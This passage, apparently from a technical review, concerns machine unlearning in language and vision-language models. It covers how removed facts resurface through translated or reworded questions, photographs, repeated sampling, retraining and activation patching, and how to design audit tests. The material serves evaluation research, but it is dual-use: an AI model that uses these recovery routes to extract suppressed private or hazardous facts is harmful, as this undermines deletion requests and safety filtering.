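CAUSE also needs a target for how far to lower the probability of each answer. It takes the original model, weakens the clues to the person's identity in the name or picture, and, for many facts, uses the resulting probability of the correct answer as the target. In King's case, this would be roughly the probability of "Maine" when the model can't identify the person in the question. The target is a rough substitute for the missing reference model, and the loss also penalizes going too far below it.

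After CAUSE, accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank questions was 14% with a picture and 20% without one. Accuracy on retained facts fell from 90% to 82% with a picture and from 71% to 63% without one, much smaller drops than under joint training with NPO.

Li and colleagues then checked 149 removed facts one by one in both modalities. About 30 facts (20.1%) came back through at least one of them, and about 9 (6.0%) came back through both. The remaining 21 appeared only with the picture or only with the text. An average over the two modalities hides this. A fact that comes back in both counts twice in the sum of the two recovery rates, so the average is

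$$\frac{r_{\text{picture}} + r_{\text{text}}}{2} = \frac{r_{\text{any}} + r_{\text{both}}}{2} = \frac{0.201 + 0.060}{2} \approx 0.13.$$

The recovery rate by this average is 13%, but a user who tried both forms could recover 20% of the facts. Without the extra weight on the lagging modality, 34.9% of the facts were recovered through at least one form.

The count of 30 facts covers only free-form answers. On multiple-choice questions, CAUSE left accuracy at 28% with a picture and 34% without. Attacks that changed the text prompt also raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to 0.23 on a sample of 50 facts. Li and colleagues note that some of this overlap may come from wrong answers with similar wording.

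CAUSE is designed to suppress facts rather than remove them. The original weights still contain the facts, and anyone who has the model's files can recover them by deleting the added matrices. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but it would offer little protection for a model that anyone can download.

### Whether the model must also forget the face

These tests leave open how much information about a person a deletion request covers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, argue that removing a list of facts is not enough. They point out that the GDPR and California's privacy law define personal information, which includes biometric data, by its connection to an identifiable individual. In their view, a model has forgotten someone only if nobody can use it to identify that person or reconstruct their information.

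One study tested this with 60 invented people, each with 24 images that include faces, fingerprints and personal documents. Some questions ask for a detail about a person. Others present a record or face and ask whose it is. A third kind requires the model to combine several clues, such as a family relationship and a picture. A fourth asks whether two items belong to the same person.

After a fact was removed, models could often still identify a person from a detail even when they could no longer give the detail for that person. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of a person and a detail that Qwen3-VL could recall in both directions before the removal. After they applied a version of MMUnlearner that changes only the language part of the model, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the detail in 4% of cases but still identified the person from the detail in 60%. In some other models, questions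 asking for the detail succeeded more often than questions asking for the person.

Raw scores are hard to compare across kinds of question because some kinds are easier to guess. Sun and colleagues also tested the models before teaching them about any of the 60 people. A model at that stage can stand in for a reference model, although a true reference model would know the 55 people who were to be kept. The table shows the residual access, calculated with this stand-in, after the same version of MMUnlearner was used to remove facts about five people.

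| Question | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A detail about the person | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Whose record, detail or image it is | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Combining several clues | 1.10 | 0.11 |

The smaller model answered questions that combine clues as well after the removal as before, even though it had lost most of its ability to answer direct questions. Sun and colleagues see the same pattern in the larger model, where accuracy was 33% on combined clues and 14% on details. But the larger model had scored 29% on combined clues before it learned about any of these people, so little of the 33% reflects remaining knowledge. Its thorough removal also reduced accuracy on details about the other 55 people from 100% to 64%.

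Sun and colleagues also warn that removal can make it easier to link two items to the same person. In the larger model, the share of correct matches for the removed people rose from 65% to 77.5%. The correct answer to every question was "yes", and judging by the percentages there were probably only 40 questions, so the rise would be five more yes answers. Some questions also show two photographs of the same face, which the model can compare without remembering the person. Matching a face to a fingerprint or a document is better evidence that the model still links them to the same person.

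Whether unlearning should also make a model unable to recognize a person's face depends on what the forget set contains. If Stephen King asked a company to remove only his birthplace, a reference model would have been trained on everything else about him, including captioned photographs. It would recognize him but might not be able to identify his birthplace. If unlearning left a model unable to recognize King, it would have removed too much.

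When a private person wants a company to delete everything about them, the forget set includes their photographs, and a reference model could not name them from a picture of their face. The link between face and name may be the most important one to remove. If it remains, a stranger could photograph the person in the street, get their name from the model and look up the rest elsewhere, even if the model had lost every other fact about them.

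## Whether removal acts on the knowledge or on the form of the question

A model that no longer answers a direct question can still give the answer when the question is translated, relies on a chain of facts, or uses a photograph. There are several possible explanations, and each predicts that different questions will recover the fact.

The model may have learned to refuse or answer wrongly when an input resembles those used in the removal. If so, it should still give the correct answer to any question that looks different enough, even if that answer is the same word as before.

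The model may instead have learned to avoid certain answer words. If training made "Maine" improbable wherever Stephen King comes up, rewording the question won't bring back the fact, but asking for a different form of answer should, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the word spelled out letter by letter.

A third possibility is that the removal blocked only one way of retrieving the fact. The model may no longer give Stephen King's birthplace when prompted with his name, but still give it when prompted with his photograph or the title of one of his novels.

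Finally, the removal may have weakened the fact by a similar amount in every form of the question, so that it survives only in the forms where it was strongest before. In that case, the fact should survive in the same forms whichever form the removal used.

The table shows which of these explanations predict six of the results from earlier sections.

| Result | Reaction to trained inputs | Avoidance of answer words | Broken route | General weakening |
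|---|---|---|---|---|
| After refusal tuning on questions, the model still fills in blanks | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| After GA on prose, the model can still spell out the answer | Possibly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| After removal in romanized Hindi, the fact survives in Devanagari | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| After SimNPO, translating the answer too recovers more than translating only the question | No | Yes | No | No |
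| After removal with text, a photograph recovers the fact | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| After removal in English, a model taught in Turkish also fails in Turkish | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No single explanation predicts all six, so different methods probably do different things. Refusal tuning fits the first column best, and gradient ascent (GA) fits the second best. ROCR, the concept redirection method of Ye and colleagues, is designed to break the link between the name and the knowledge.

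The Turkish result is the hardest to explain by surface form, because Xiang and colleagues used only English questions and answers for that removal. The similarity of two inputs also seems to depend on how the model represents them, not just on how they look. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on captions to avoid unsafe requests, it also avoided more of the unsafe requests that came with images.

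### Comparing losses in log-odds

General weakening can easily look like an effect of form. Probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0, so the same amount of damage shows up as a small loss in one form and a large loss in another. Log-odds remove these limits:

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A drop of 3 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.982 to 0.731 and a probability of 0.731 to 0.119. If a removal caused this same drop in two forms of a question that started at those probabilities, one form would lose about a quarter of its probability and the other would lose 84%. Unequal losses in probability alone therefore don't show that a removal was specific to one form.

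The next table applies this test to three experiments. The Hindi figures from Skow and colleagues are probabilities of one correct answer. The other figures are the shares of questions answered correctly in the UNLINK-VL tests by Liu and colleagues and among the reworded questions of Choi, Yang and Park.

| Removal | Question | Before | After | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanized Hindi | Romanized | 0.538 | below 0.001 | more than 7 |
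| Romanized Hindi | Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 | 1.1 |
| NPO with text | Target named | 0.851 | 0.498 | 1.75 |
| NPO with text | Target pictured | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.66 |
| BLUR, two authors | Original wording | 0.825 | 0.360 | 2.13 |
| BLUR, two authors | New wording | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.04 |

In the Hindi example, an equal drop of 7 in log-odds would have lowered the Devanagari probability from 0.984 to about 0.05, but it stayed at 0.955. The BLUR result is also clear, because the model knew the answers less well in the new wording even before removal. General weakening should therefore have hurt that wording most. An equal drop would have left 11% of the answers correct, but 49% were correct.

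The Hindi probabilities are corrected for length, so 0.955 is a typical probability per token, not the chance that the model writes the whole answer. For a 20-token answer in Devanagari, the chance of the whole answer would be 0.72 before the removal and 0.40 after it, a drop of 1.4 in log-odds. The romanized drop would exceed 125. The romanized drop is still much larger, but the sizes of both drops depend heavily on the measure.

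Average accuracy has a different problem. It can make a question form with a wider spread of easy and hard questions seem less damaged than it is. Suppose a model has a 0.99 probability of answering each of half the questions correctly and a 0.5 probability for each of the rest. If every question drops by 3 in log-odds, average accuracy falls from 0.745 to 0.439, and converting those averages to log-odds gives a drop of only 1.3. A difference in spread could partly explain the gap between 0.66 and 1.75 in UNLINK-VL.

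### Swapping the form used in the removal

Changing the form used in training gives a test that doesn't depend on the scale. If each removal weakened the fact everywhere, the same removal should be stronger on every kind of question. In UNLINK-VL, the stronger removal depends on the kind of question. On questions that name the target, NPO with text was stronger, leaving 49.8% of the answers correct, compared with 62.9% for NPO with images. On questions with a picture, NPO with images was stronger, leaving 45.2% correct, compared with 71.0% for NPO with text. A difference in difficulty between the two kinds of question cannot produce this reversal, so general weakening cannot be the whole explanation.

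Swapping the question sets about scientific claims produced the same reversal on Llama 3, with each set losing more when it was used for the removal.

Skow and colleagues swapped the scripts in their Hindi experiment in the same way. Let $d_{ij}$ be the rise in the answer's negative log-probability when the removal used script $i$ and the question used script $j$, with $D$ for Devanagari and $R$ for romanized. The advantage of a matching script is

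$$\frac{d_{DD} + d_{RR}}{2} - \frac{d_{DR} + d_{RD}}{2}.$$

If one script is more fragile, that fragility adds the same amount to both halves and cancels out. If removal caused only general weakening, the advantage should therefore be near zero, provided the two removals are about equally strong. Skow and colleagues measured advantages of 6.05 for SimNPO (95% interval 5.83 to 6.27) and 8.26 for RMU (95% interval 7.66 to 8.80), both far from zero.

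However, some forgetting carries over from one form of question to another. Even when measured in log-odds, NPO with images hurt performance on named questions more for target facts (1.21) than for retained facts (0.70), so it must have changed the target facts themselves or a part of the model that both kinds of question use.

### Correct answers that prove little

Recovering an answer with a new form doesn't always show that the model kept the fact. It may have guessed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, deal with this by restricting their definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after a perfect removal should look the same, apart from chance differences in training.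 In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after removal, the mutual information must be zero:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the mutual information between the weights and the year is zero, even someone with full access to the weights could do no better than chance at finding the year. King's birthplace would not be a good test of this definition because a model could guess it.

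The model may also have deduced the answer from facts that remained. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* tested 55 facts about invented family relationships, where one fact often follows from others. Blocking every deduction of a single fact could require removing more than ten facts. On four models, none of four methods removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% accuracy on the rest.

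Models are also inconsistent before removal. Xiang and colleagues taught a Qwen model about the TOFU authors in English, and it scored 93 on English questions but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. After removal in English, it scored about 6 on Turkish questions, and an auditor might wrongly credit that low score to the removal.

Inconsistent answers can also look like a leak. Before BLUR removed anything, the model answered 82.5% of the questions correctly in the original wording and 50% in the new wording. If success in one wording were unrelated to success in the other, the model would fail the original and pass the new version on about 9% of questions ($0.175 \times 0.50$). The true figure is probably lower, because a model that knows a fact well tends to pass both. Still, a study that counts facts the model fails to give in one form but gives in another should make the same count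 before the removal.

### Facts that stay hidden until retraining

Failure on every tested form of a question does not prove that the knowledge was removed, either. In Pan and Wang's follow-up test, the Llama 3 model treated with RMU did little better than chance on hazardous biology, even when they barred it from repeating its first answer. Deeb and Roger point out that probes also find little in the activations of RMU models, but hand-written attack prompts can still extract hazardous information from these models.

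In their own test for such hidden facts, they remove a large set of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. They choose facts that reveal little about each other, so relearning the date of one event should not teach the model the date of another. If the facts left out of retraining come back, the model must have kept them.

Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the test. Three of their datasets cover facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU questions in groups with little overlap, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. For a fourth, they first taught the model random birth years of invented people. They ran the removals on plain text and used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers.

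The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, both measured on facts left out of the retraining. For the three pretrained datasets, it was at least 88% with every method, at settings where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material.

The rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, and

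$$\frac{52.8 - 25}{60 - 25} \approx 79\%$$

of its advantage over guessing would have returned. That is still most of the knowledge.

For the invented birth years, the recovery rate remained high after RMU but was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% would mean that retraining recovered almost nothing beyond guessing.

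So at least two of the methods may remove facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning but mostly hide facts it learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that the changes from fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse. However, they used only one dataset of this kind, and the names of TOFU's invented authors did return after further training on questions with the same sentence pattern. Still, their result supports the worry that removal methods tested on invented people may not work on real ones.

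The need to protect other knowledge doesn't seem to explain why removal fails. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates of historical events.

The researchers also built a case in which they knew the facts were still in the model. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers, where the facts were stored, and ran the removal on the second half. Accuracy on the target birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%, so the test detected facts that the model had kept.

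The relearning test could miss hidden facts if the model stored each one in a different place, because relearning some might not reveal the rest. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. The test also needs facts that don't overlap, so it can't be used for skills such as programming.

Retraining on some facts can bring back others only if it undoes a change that affected many facts at once, such as a learned reaction to a type of question or a block on the output. If the removal had damaged each fact separately, relearning the date of one event would not bring back the date of another.

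### Reading a fact from the activations

Researchers can also look for hidden facts in a model's activations, but the model can't necessarily use every fact that can be read from them. The 2024 probes of the Harry Potter model had this weakness. Xiang and colleagues also caution that similar activations in two languages don't show that the model retrieves the same fact.

A fact can also remain in the model without being detectable by the logit lens. This common technique passes a middle layer's activations straight to the model's output step to see which words they favor. If the removal has rotated or distorted the activations, the output step can no longer decode the fact from them, although later layers might still correct the distortion.

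In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) give the original model a TOFU question with its correct answer. At one layer, they replace the activations from which the model predicts the answer with those of another model. They then run the original model's later layers on the replaced activations and record how much the answer's log-probability drops.

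They first insert activations from the reference model, which never saw the fact. The drop $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ shows how much layer $l$ contributes to knowledge of the fact. They then insert activations from the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The Unlearning Depth Score is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l} \text{, limited to the range from 0 to 1.}$$

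The sums include only layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means that the original model can still recover the whole fact from the unlearned model's activations, and 1 means that it can recover no more than it can from the reference model's. As a check, Lee and colleagues scored a 1-billion-parameter model that had never been trained on half of the test facts, and it got 0.496.

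In one example, a model trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" was supposed to forget that an author writes "historical fiction". Measured with the logit lens, the removal had erased 80% of this fact, but the UDS was only 0.21, and the original model recovered nearly all of the fact in the middle layers.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well 20 measures separate 30 models trained with the target facts from 30 trained without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the UDS scored 0.971, TOFU's truth ratio 0.947, the logit lens 0.927 and the overlap of the model's replies 0.722. They suggest counting a fact as erased when the UDS is above 0.77.

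For each method, they then picked the version with the best balance of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

| Method | UDS |
|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |

None of these methods reached 0.77, although two others did. The scores are also well above zero, so most of the methods probably removed part of the information about TOFU's invented authors and hid the rest.

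One refusal-tuned model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 on every other kind. Lee and colleagues think "I don't know" works like a denial when the true answer is "yes", and so changes the model more deeply. But there were only 21 such questions. "Yes" is also easy to guess, which makes $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ small and the ratio less reliable.

The UDS measures the information left in the model, not what a user can get from it. The later layers in the test belong to the original model, which contains the fact and may be able to produce it from a faint trace that the unlearned model can no longer use. A low score therefore indicates that someone with access to the weights might recover the fact, but it doesn't show that any question will elicit it.

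### Which parts of the model change

Other experiments ask where the removal leaves its mark. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer in which models seem to store much of their factual knowledge. Such a block works somewhat like a lookup table. It holds a fixed set of value vectors $v_i$, and for each input it computes a coefficient $m_i$ that determines how much of each vector goes into the output:

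$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Removing a fact could change the stored vectors or only the coefficients that activate them. It could also change attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

To distinguish these, Hong and colleagues used DPO and gradient difference to remove ten well-known concepts from each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They then restored one component at a time to its original state, in groups of five neighboring layers, and measured how far the output moved back toward the original model's. Their score is 0 if restoring the component doesn't help and 1 if it fully brings back the original output.

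Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring attention raised the score to over 0.3 in some layers, and restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. When both attention and the coefficients were restored, the score peaked above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the stored knowledge in place and change how the model retrieves it.

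The high scores are less informative than they seem. The restored coefficients come from the original model answering the same question, so inserting them near the output largely replays the original answer. The near-zero score for the value vectors is better evidence, since it means changes to those vectors did not cause the forgetting. But restoring five layers at a time could miss an effect that depends on small changes in every layer of the model.

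The importance of the last layers fits the results of Xiang and colleagues and adds to the doubts about the two pathways that Shah and colleagues proposed. Xiang and colleagues also found that the removal moved the activations away from where they had been both before and after the model learned the facts.

A change near the output would also explain some of the damage to other knowledge. When Hong and colleagues ran the removal for longer, answers to unrelated questions drifted from the originals along with answers about the targets. This happened with all four methods they tried, including NPO.

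Evidence from inside the models favors the view that removal changes access to knowledge rather than erasing it, most clearly for facts learned in pretraining. But the change can extend beyond one form of question, because a block near the output can stop the answer to many different questions. A user may need an unusual form of the question, or access to the weights, to get around the block.

### Whether suppression should count as unlearning

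If most methods leave the knowledge in place, "unlearning" may be the wrong word for them. Yoon and colleagues argue this in a position paper that reserves the term for removals that produce a model matching the reference model. They classify refusal tuning as alignment and the Harry Potter method, which teaches the model replacement text, as knowledge editing.

One of their reasons is that many requests don't specify any data. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to facts about his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Someone has to decide what the model may still say, which is a policy choice. Nobody has to make that choice when the forget set is defined, because a model retrained without that data shows which answers should survive.

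They also think loose use of the word has distorted testing. When a test counts wrong answers as forgetting, a method scores best by blocking answers to that test's questions. TOFU includes a reference model to guard against this, but several later studies used TOFU's questions without comparing their results with that model. By their account, RWKU measures how robustly a model suppresses knowledge, and WMDP measures whether it has lost a dangerous ability.

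Their strongest example involves a skill. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. A model retrained without the solutions would lack any skill that came only from them, so refusing to answer is not the same as unlearning.

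The main objection is that suppressing an answer is often enough. If the danger is that users will obtain private data or unsafe instructions, reliably keeping these out of a model's answers prevents it. Ren and colleagues accept suppression for filtering harmful knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues agree that it is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not strictly require removing information. They still prefer removal as a target because a model's resistance to every possible attack is hard to measure, and researchers tend to overestimate it.

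The experiments on query form weaken this objection but do not refute it. Suppression is enough only if it works for the questions users will ask, including those in other languages or with a photograph attached. A developer who relies on suppression therefore needs broader tests than one who could show that the information is gone.

Critics can also object that nobody can retrain a large model for each request. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be hard to reach and still be the right definition, and that researchers can compare their results with a stated substitute, such as a version of the model from before it was trained on the data. As a compromise, they would accept keeping "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each has a clear guarantee and a matching test.

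Meeting their definition does not guarantee that personal data is gone from a model. If a company removes one web page that gives a person's birthplace but a second page in the training data repeats it, a model retrained without the first page can still state the birthplace. By their definition, the company has unlearned the first page perfectly. To keep the chatbot from revealing the birthplace, the company must either add the second page to the forget set or suppress the answer as well.

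## How to choose the questions that test a removal

A developer can test only some of the ways of asking for a fact, and the choice of questions can determine whether the removal passes. Before writing any questions, the developer has to decide which query forms the removal should withstand and what quantity the test should estimate.

### Average, worst form and repeated attempts

The population of query forms for a fact is the full list of ways of asking that matter for the purpose at hand. Each form $q$ has a weight $w_q$, and the weights add up to one. If $L_q$ is the probability that the model reveals the fact in form $q$, a test can estimate three quantities:

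$$\text{average leak} = \sum_q w_q L_q$$

$$\text{worst-form leak} = \max_q L_q$$

$$\text{any-of-}k\text{ leak} = P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts succeeds})$$

The average suits a company that wants to know how often ordinary users will come across the fact. The company should then weight each form of question by how often its users ask it. A plain average over the 174 language versions in Skow and colleagues' test would give English less than 1% of the weight, however many of a chatbot's users write in English.

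A removal made for a legal deletion request should be judged by the question form that recovers the fact most often. A low average across forms does little to protect a private person if the model still states their address whenever someone asks in Russian.

The any-of-$k$ leak represents a searcher who keeps trying. $k$ must be fixed, because with enough attempts even a model that never saw the fact will guess it. The measure also assumes that the searcher can recognize the right answer. A searcher with a hundred candidate phone numbers can call each one to check, but a list of a hundred different birthplaces tells them little.

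The average doesn't determine the any-of-$k$ leak. Suppose each of 20 forms leaks 5% of the time. If the forms leak independently, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Suppose a tester asks about each removed fact in 20 forms, and each form recovers 5% of the facts on average. If the same facts leak in every form, the other 19 attempts recover nothing new and the total stays at 5%. Other patterns can give the same average. For example, if a tenth of the facts leak half the time in every form and the rest never leak, the average is still 5%, but 20 attempts recover about 10% of the facts. The tester therefore has to ask about the same fact in many forms and count the successes for each fact.

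These quantities also differ widely in models that have had nothing removed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3 answered 29.6% correctly on average, 51.0% in at least one wording, and 13.1% in every wording. Of the questions it got wrong in the original wording, it got a third right in some other wording. An any-of-$k$ figure therefore needs to be compared with the same figure for the original model and, where one exists, the reference model.

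### How many questions are enough

If a share $r$ of question forms leaks the removed fact, the probability that none of $n$ forms chosen independently at random leaks it is $(1-r)^n$. For $r = 5\%$, this drops below 5% at $n = 59$, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$. A tester who finds no leak in 59 such forms can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 forms with no leak.

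This limit applies to the average across all questions, so a single form can exceed it. If one form always leaks but makes up only 1% of the questions, a random sample of 59 will miss it 55% of the time.

Tests with several facts raise a different problem, because questions about the same fact tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population and shows how to calculate the error when they come in related groups. With $m$ forms for each fact and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for two forms of the same fact, his formula implies that $n$ questions are worth only

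$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table uses $\rho = 0.5$.

| Facts | Forms per fact | Questions | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 667 |

With 100 facts and 20 forms each, 2,000 questions provide about as much information as 190 independent ones. If the measured leak is 5%, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 2,000 independent questions. Adding more forms per fact hardly helps, but spreading the same 2,000 questions over 400 facts more than triples the information they provide.

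The real correlation varies between tests. On a test of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, Miller found an error 1.88 times as large as the naive one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. Those figures come from ordinary models, and the correlation may well differ after a removal. Many evaluations are still published without any error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations.

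Extra question forms add little precision to the average leak, but they are still worth including because the worst-form and any-of-$k$ leaks depend on them. They also matter when a deletion request covers, for example, a dozen facts about one person. Those facts are the whole population, so the remaining uncertainty is about the forms.

### Estimating many forms on a small budget

Testing 100 forms of every question costs 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, found a way to estimate the results for all 100 at about twice the cost of one. They worked with prompt templates on general tests such as MMLU, not with removed facts. Their method, PromptEval, runs a small share of the combinations of template and question and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes

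$$P(\text{template } i \text{ succeeds on question } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is how easy template $i$ makes the questions, $\beta_j$ is how hard question $j$ is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each template runs on about the same number of questions, and each question appears with about the same number of templates, so that no row or column is left almost empty.

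The result is a distribution of scores over templates. Maia Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. In a removal test, the median would measure how much leaks when the question takes a typical form, and the 95% quantile would measure how much a skilled searcher could find.

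PromptEval would probably estimate the average leak of each form well, but it is a poor tool for finding individual leaks. Its simple formula has one number for the form and one for the fact, but none for their combination. If one fact survives only in Hindi and another only in picture questions, the formula underestimates both leaks because it spreads them over many combinations. Leaks like these are common after removals, so a tester who needs the worst case for each fact has to test each combination directly.

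Some later studies choose the kinds of change in advance. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five, including light rewording, reordered instructions and a change of format, with 500 examples for each combination of model, dataset and kind of change. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) separates changes of vocabulary from changes of sentence structure. This design shows which kinds of change matter, which a single average over mixed paraphrases would hide.

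### Sampling several replies to one question

Many removal tests record a single reply to each question, which the model forms by always choosing its most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different reply. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what this adds. Their score, leak@k, is the expected leak in the most revealing of $k$ replies to the same question:

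$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right],$$

where $S_i$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well reply $i$ matches the removed answer.

Taking just $k$ replies and keeping the highest score gives a correct estimate on average, but a noisy one. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead sample $n = 200$ replies and calculate the average maximum over all possible groups of $k$. When each reply either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the $n$ replies leak, this comes to

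$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a random group of $k$ replies contains no leak. If 10 of 200 replies leak, leak@20 is 66%, close to the 64% from the earlier example with independent forms.

The table shows results for a small Llama 3.2 model after the removal of 20 TOFU authors, with unrestricted random sampling. An automatic check decided whether each reply implied the correct answer. The last two columns give the residual access, $R$, calculated from these scores.

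| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | $R$ at 1 | $R$ at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BLUR | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −1.41 | −2.20 |

After NPO, the model gave the removed answer at least once in 128 replies to about three quarters of the questions. The reference model did so for 62%. Most of the raw score therefore reflects lucky guesses and errors in the automatic check, and about 12 percentage points reflect remaining knowledge. This excess is larger with 128 replies than with one, so repeated sampling revealed remaining knowledge that a single reply missed.

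Another of their examples shows that a model can guess the right answer. The question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the news article also gave the correct answer, 669, in the most revealing of its 64 replies.

A leak@k score depends heavily on the sampling settings as well as the model. One common setting, top-p, restricts each choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. At $p = 0.2$, sampling more replies hardly increased leaks on TOFU, even when the other main setting, temperature, was high. A company that serves its model with a low top-p therefore faces a different risk from one that publishes the weights.

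Leak@k covers repeated asking of a question in one form. A determined searcher will also change the form, so a fuller test would sample several forms of each question and several replies to each form. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends reporting the score as a curve over $k$, which is useful here because nobody knows how many times a searcher will ask.

### Audit sets built from the removed text

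A test can also miss facts altogether. MUSE, a widely used benchmark for testing the removal of news articles and books, has 100 questions for each of the two collections. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the text these questions cover by using a language model to extract facts from the forget set as triples. By a generous count, the questions covered 0.78% of the facts in the news articles and 7.11% of those in the books.

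Their system, LUCID, writes questions for every fact in this knowledge graph. It first extracts a second graph from the retain set and deletes any fact that appears in both, since a reference model would have learned it anyway. This removed about a third of the facts. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote about four questions for each remaining fact, using the triple and the passage it came from, which produced 69,609 questions on the news and 111,855 on the books. Shah and colleagues had built their graph from the model's own answers, so it covers what the model knew, while LUCID's covers what the removed text contained.

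The larger test led to a different conclusion. The table shows how many news questions the model answered correctly before and after gradient ascent (GA) with a retain term.

| Test and scoring | Before removal | After removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, all answer words present | 33 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 45% |
| LUCID, all answer words present | 4,688 of 69,609 | 3,702 of 69,609 | 21% |
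| MUSE, same meaning | 19 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 84% |
| LUCID, same meaning | 23,605 of 69,609 | 21,650 of 69,609 | 8% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that LUCID finds hundreds or even thousands of times as many surviving answers as MUSE. That is mostly because it asks about 700 times as many questions. The percentage reductions are more informative. When answers were judged by meaning, the removal looked 84% effective on MUSE's questions and 8% effective on LUCID's.

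Some of the surviving answers are probably guesses, because this comparison has no reference model. The questions also contain errors. In a manual check of the news data, only 76% of the extracted facts were accurate, although 91% of the answers agreed with the source text. For the books, the figures were 61% and 84%. The step that deletes shared facts also misses some, because it looks for exact matches between triples.

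In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) build test sets to show that a measure of forgetting can mislead. They noticed the problem when they removed a fantasy novel from Llama 3 and applied a standard measure to fan fiction based on the novel. The less a sentence resembled the novel in the model's internal activations, the less forgotten it appeared.

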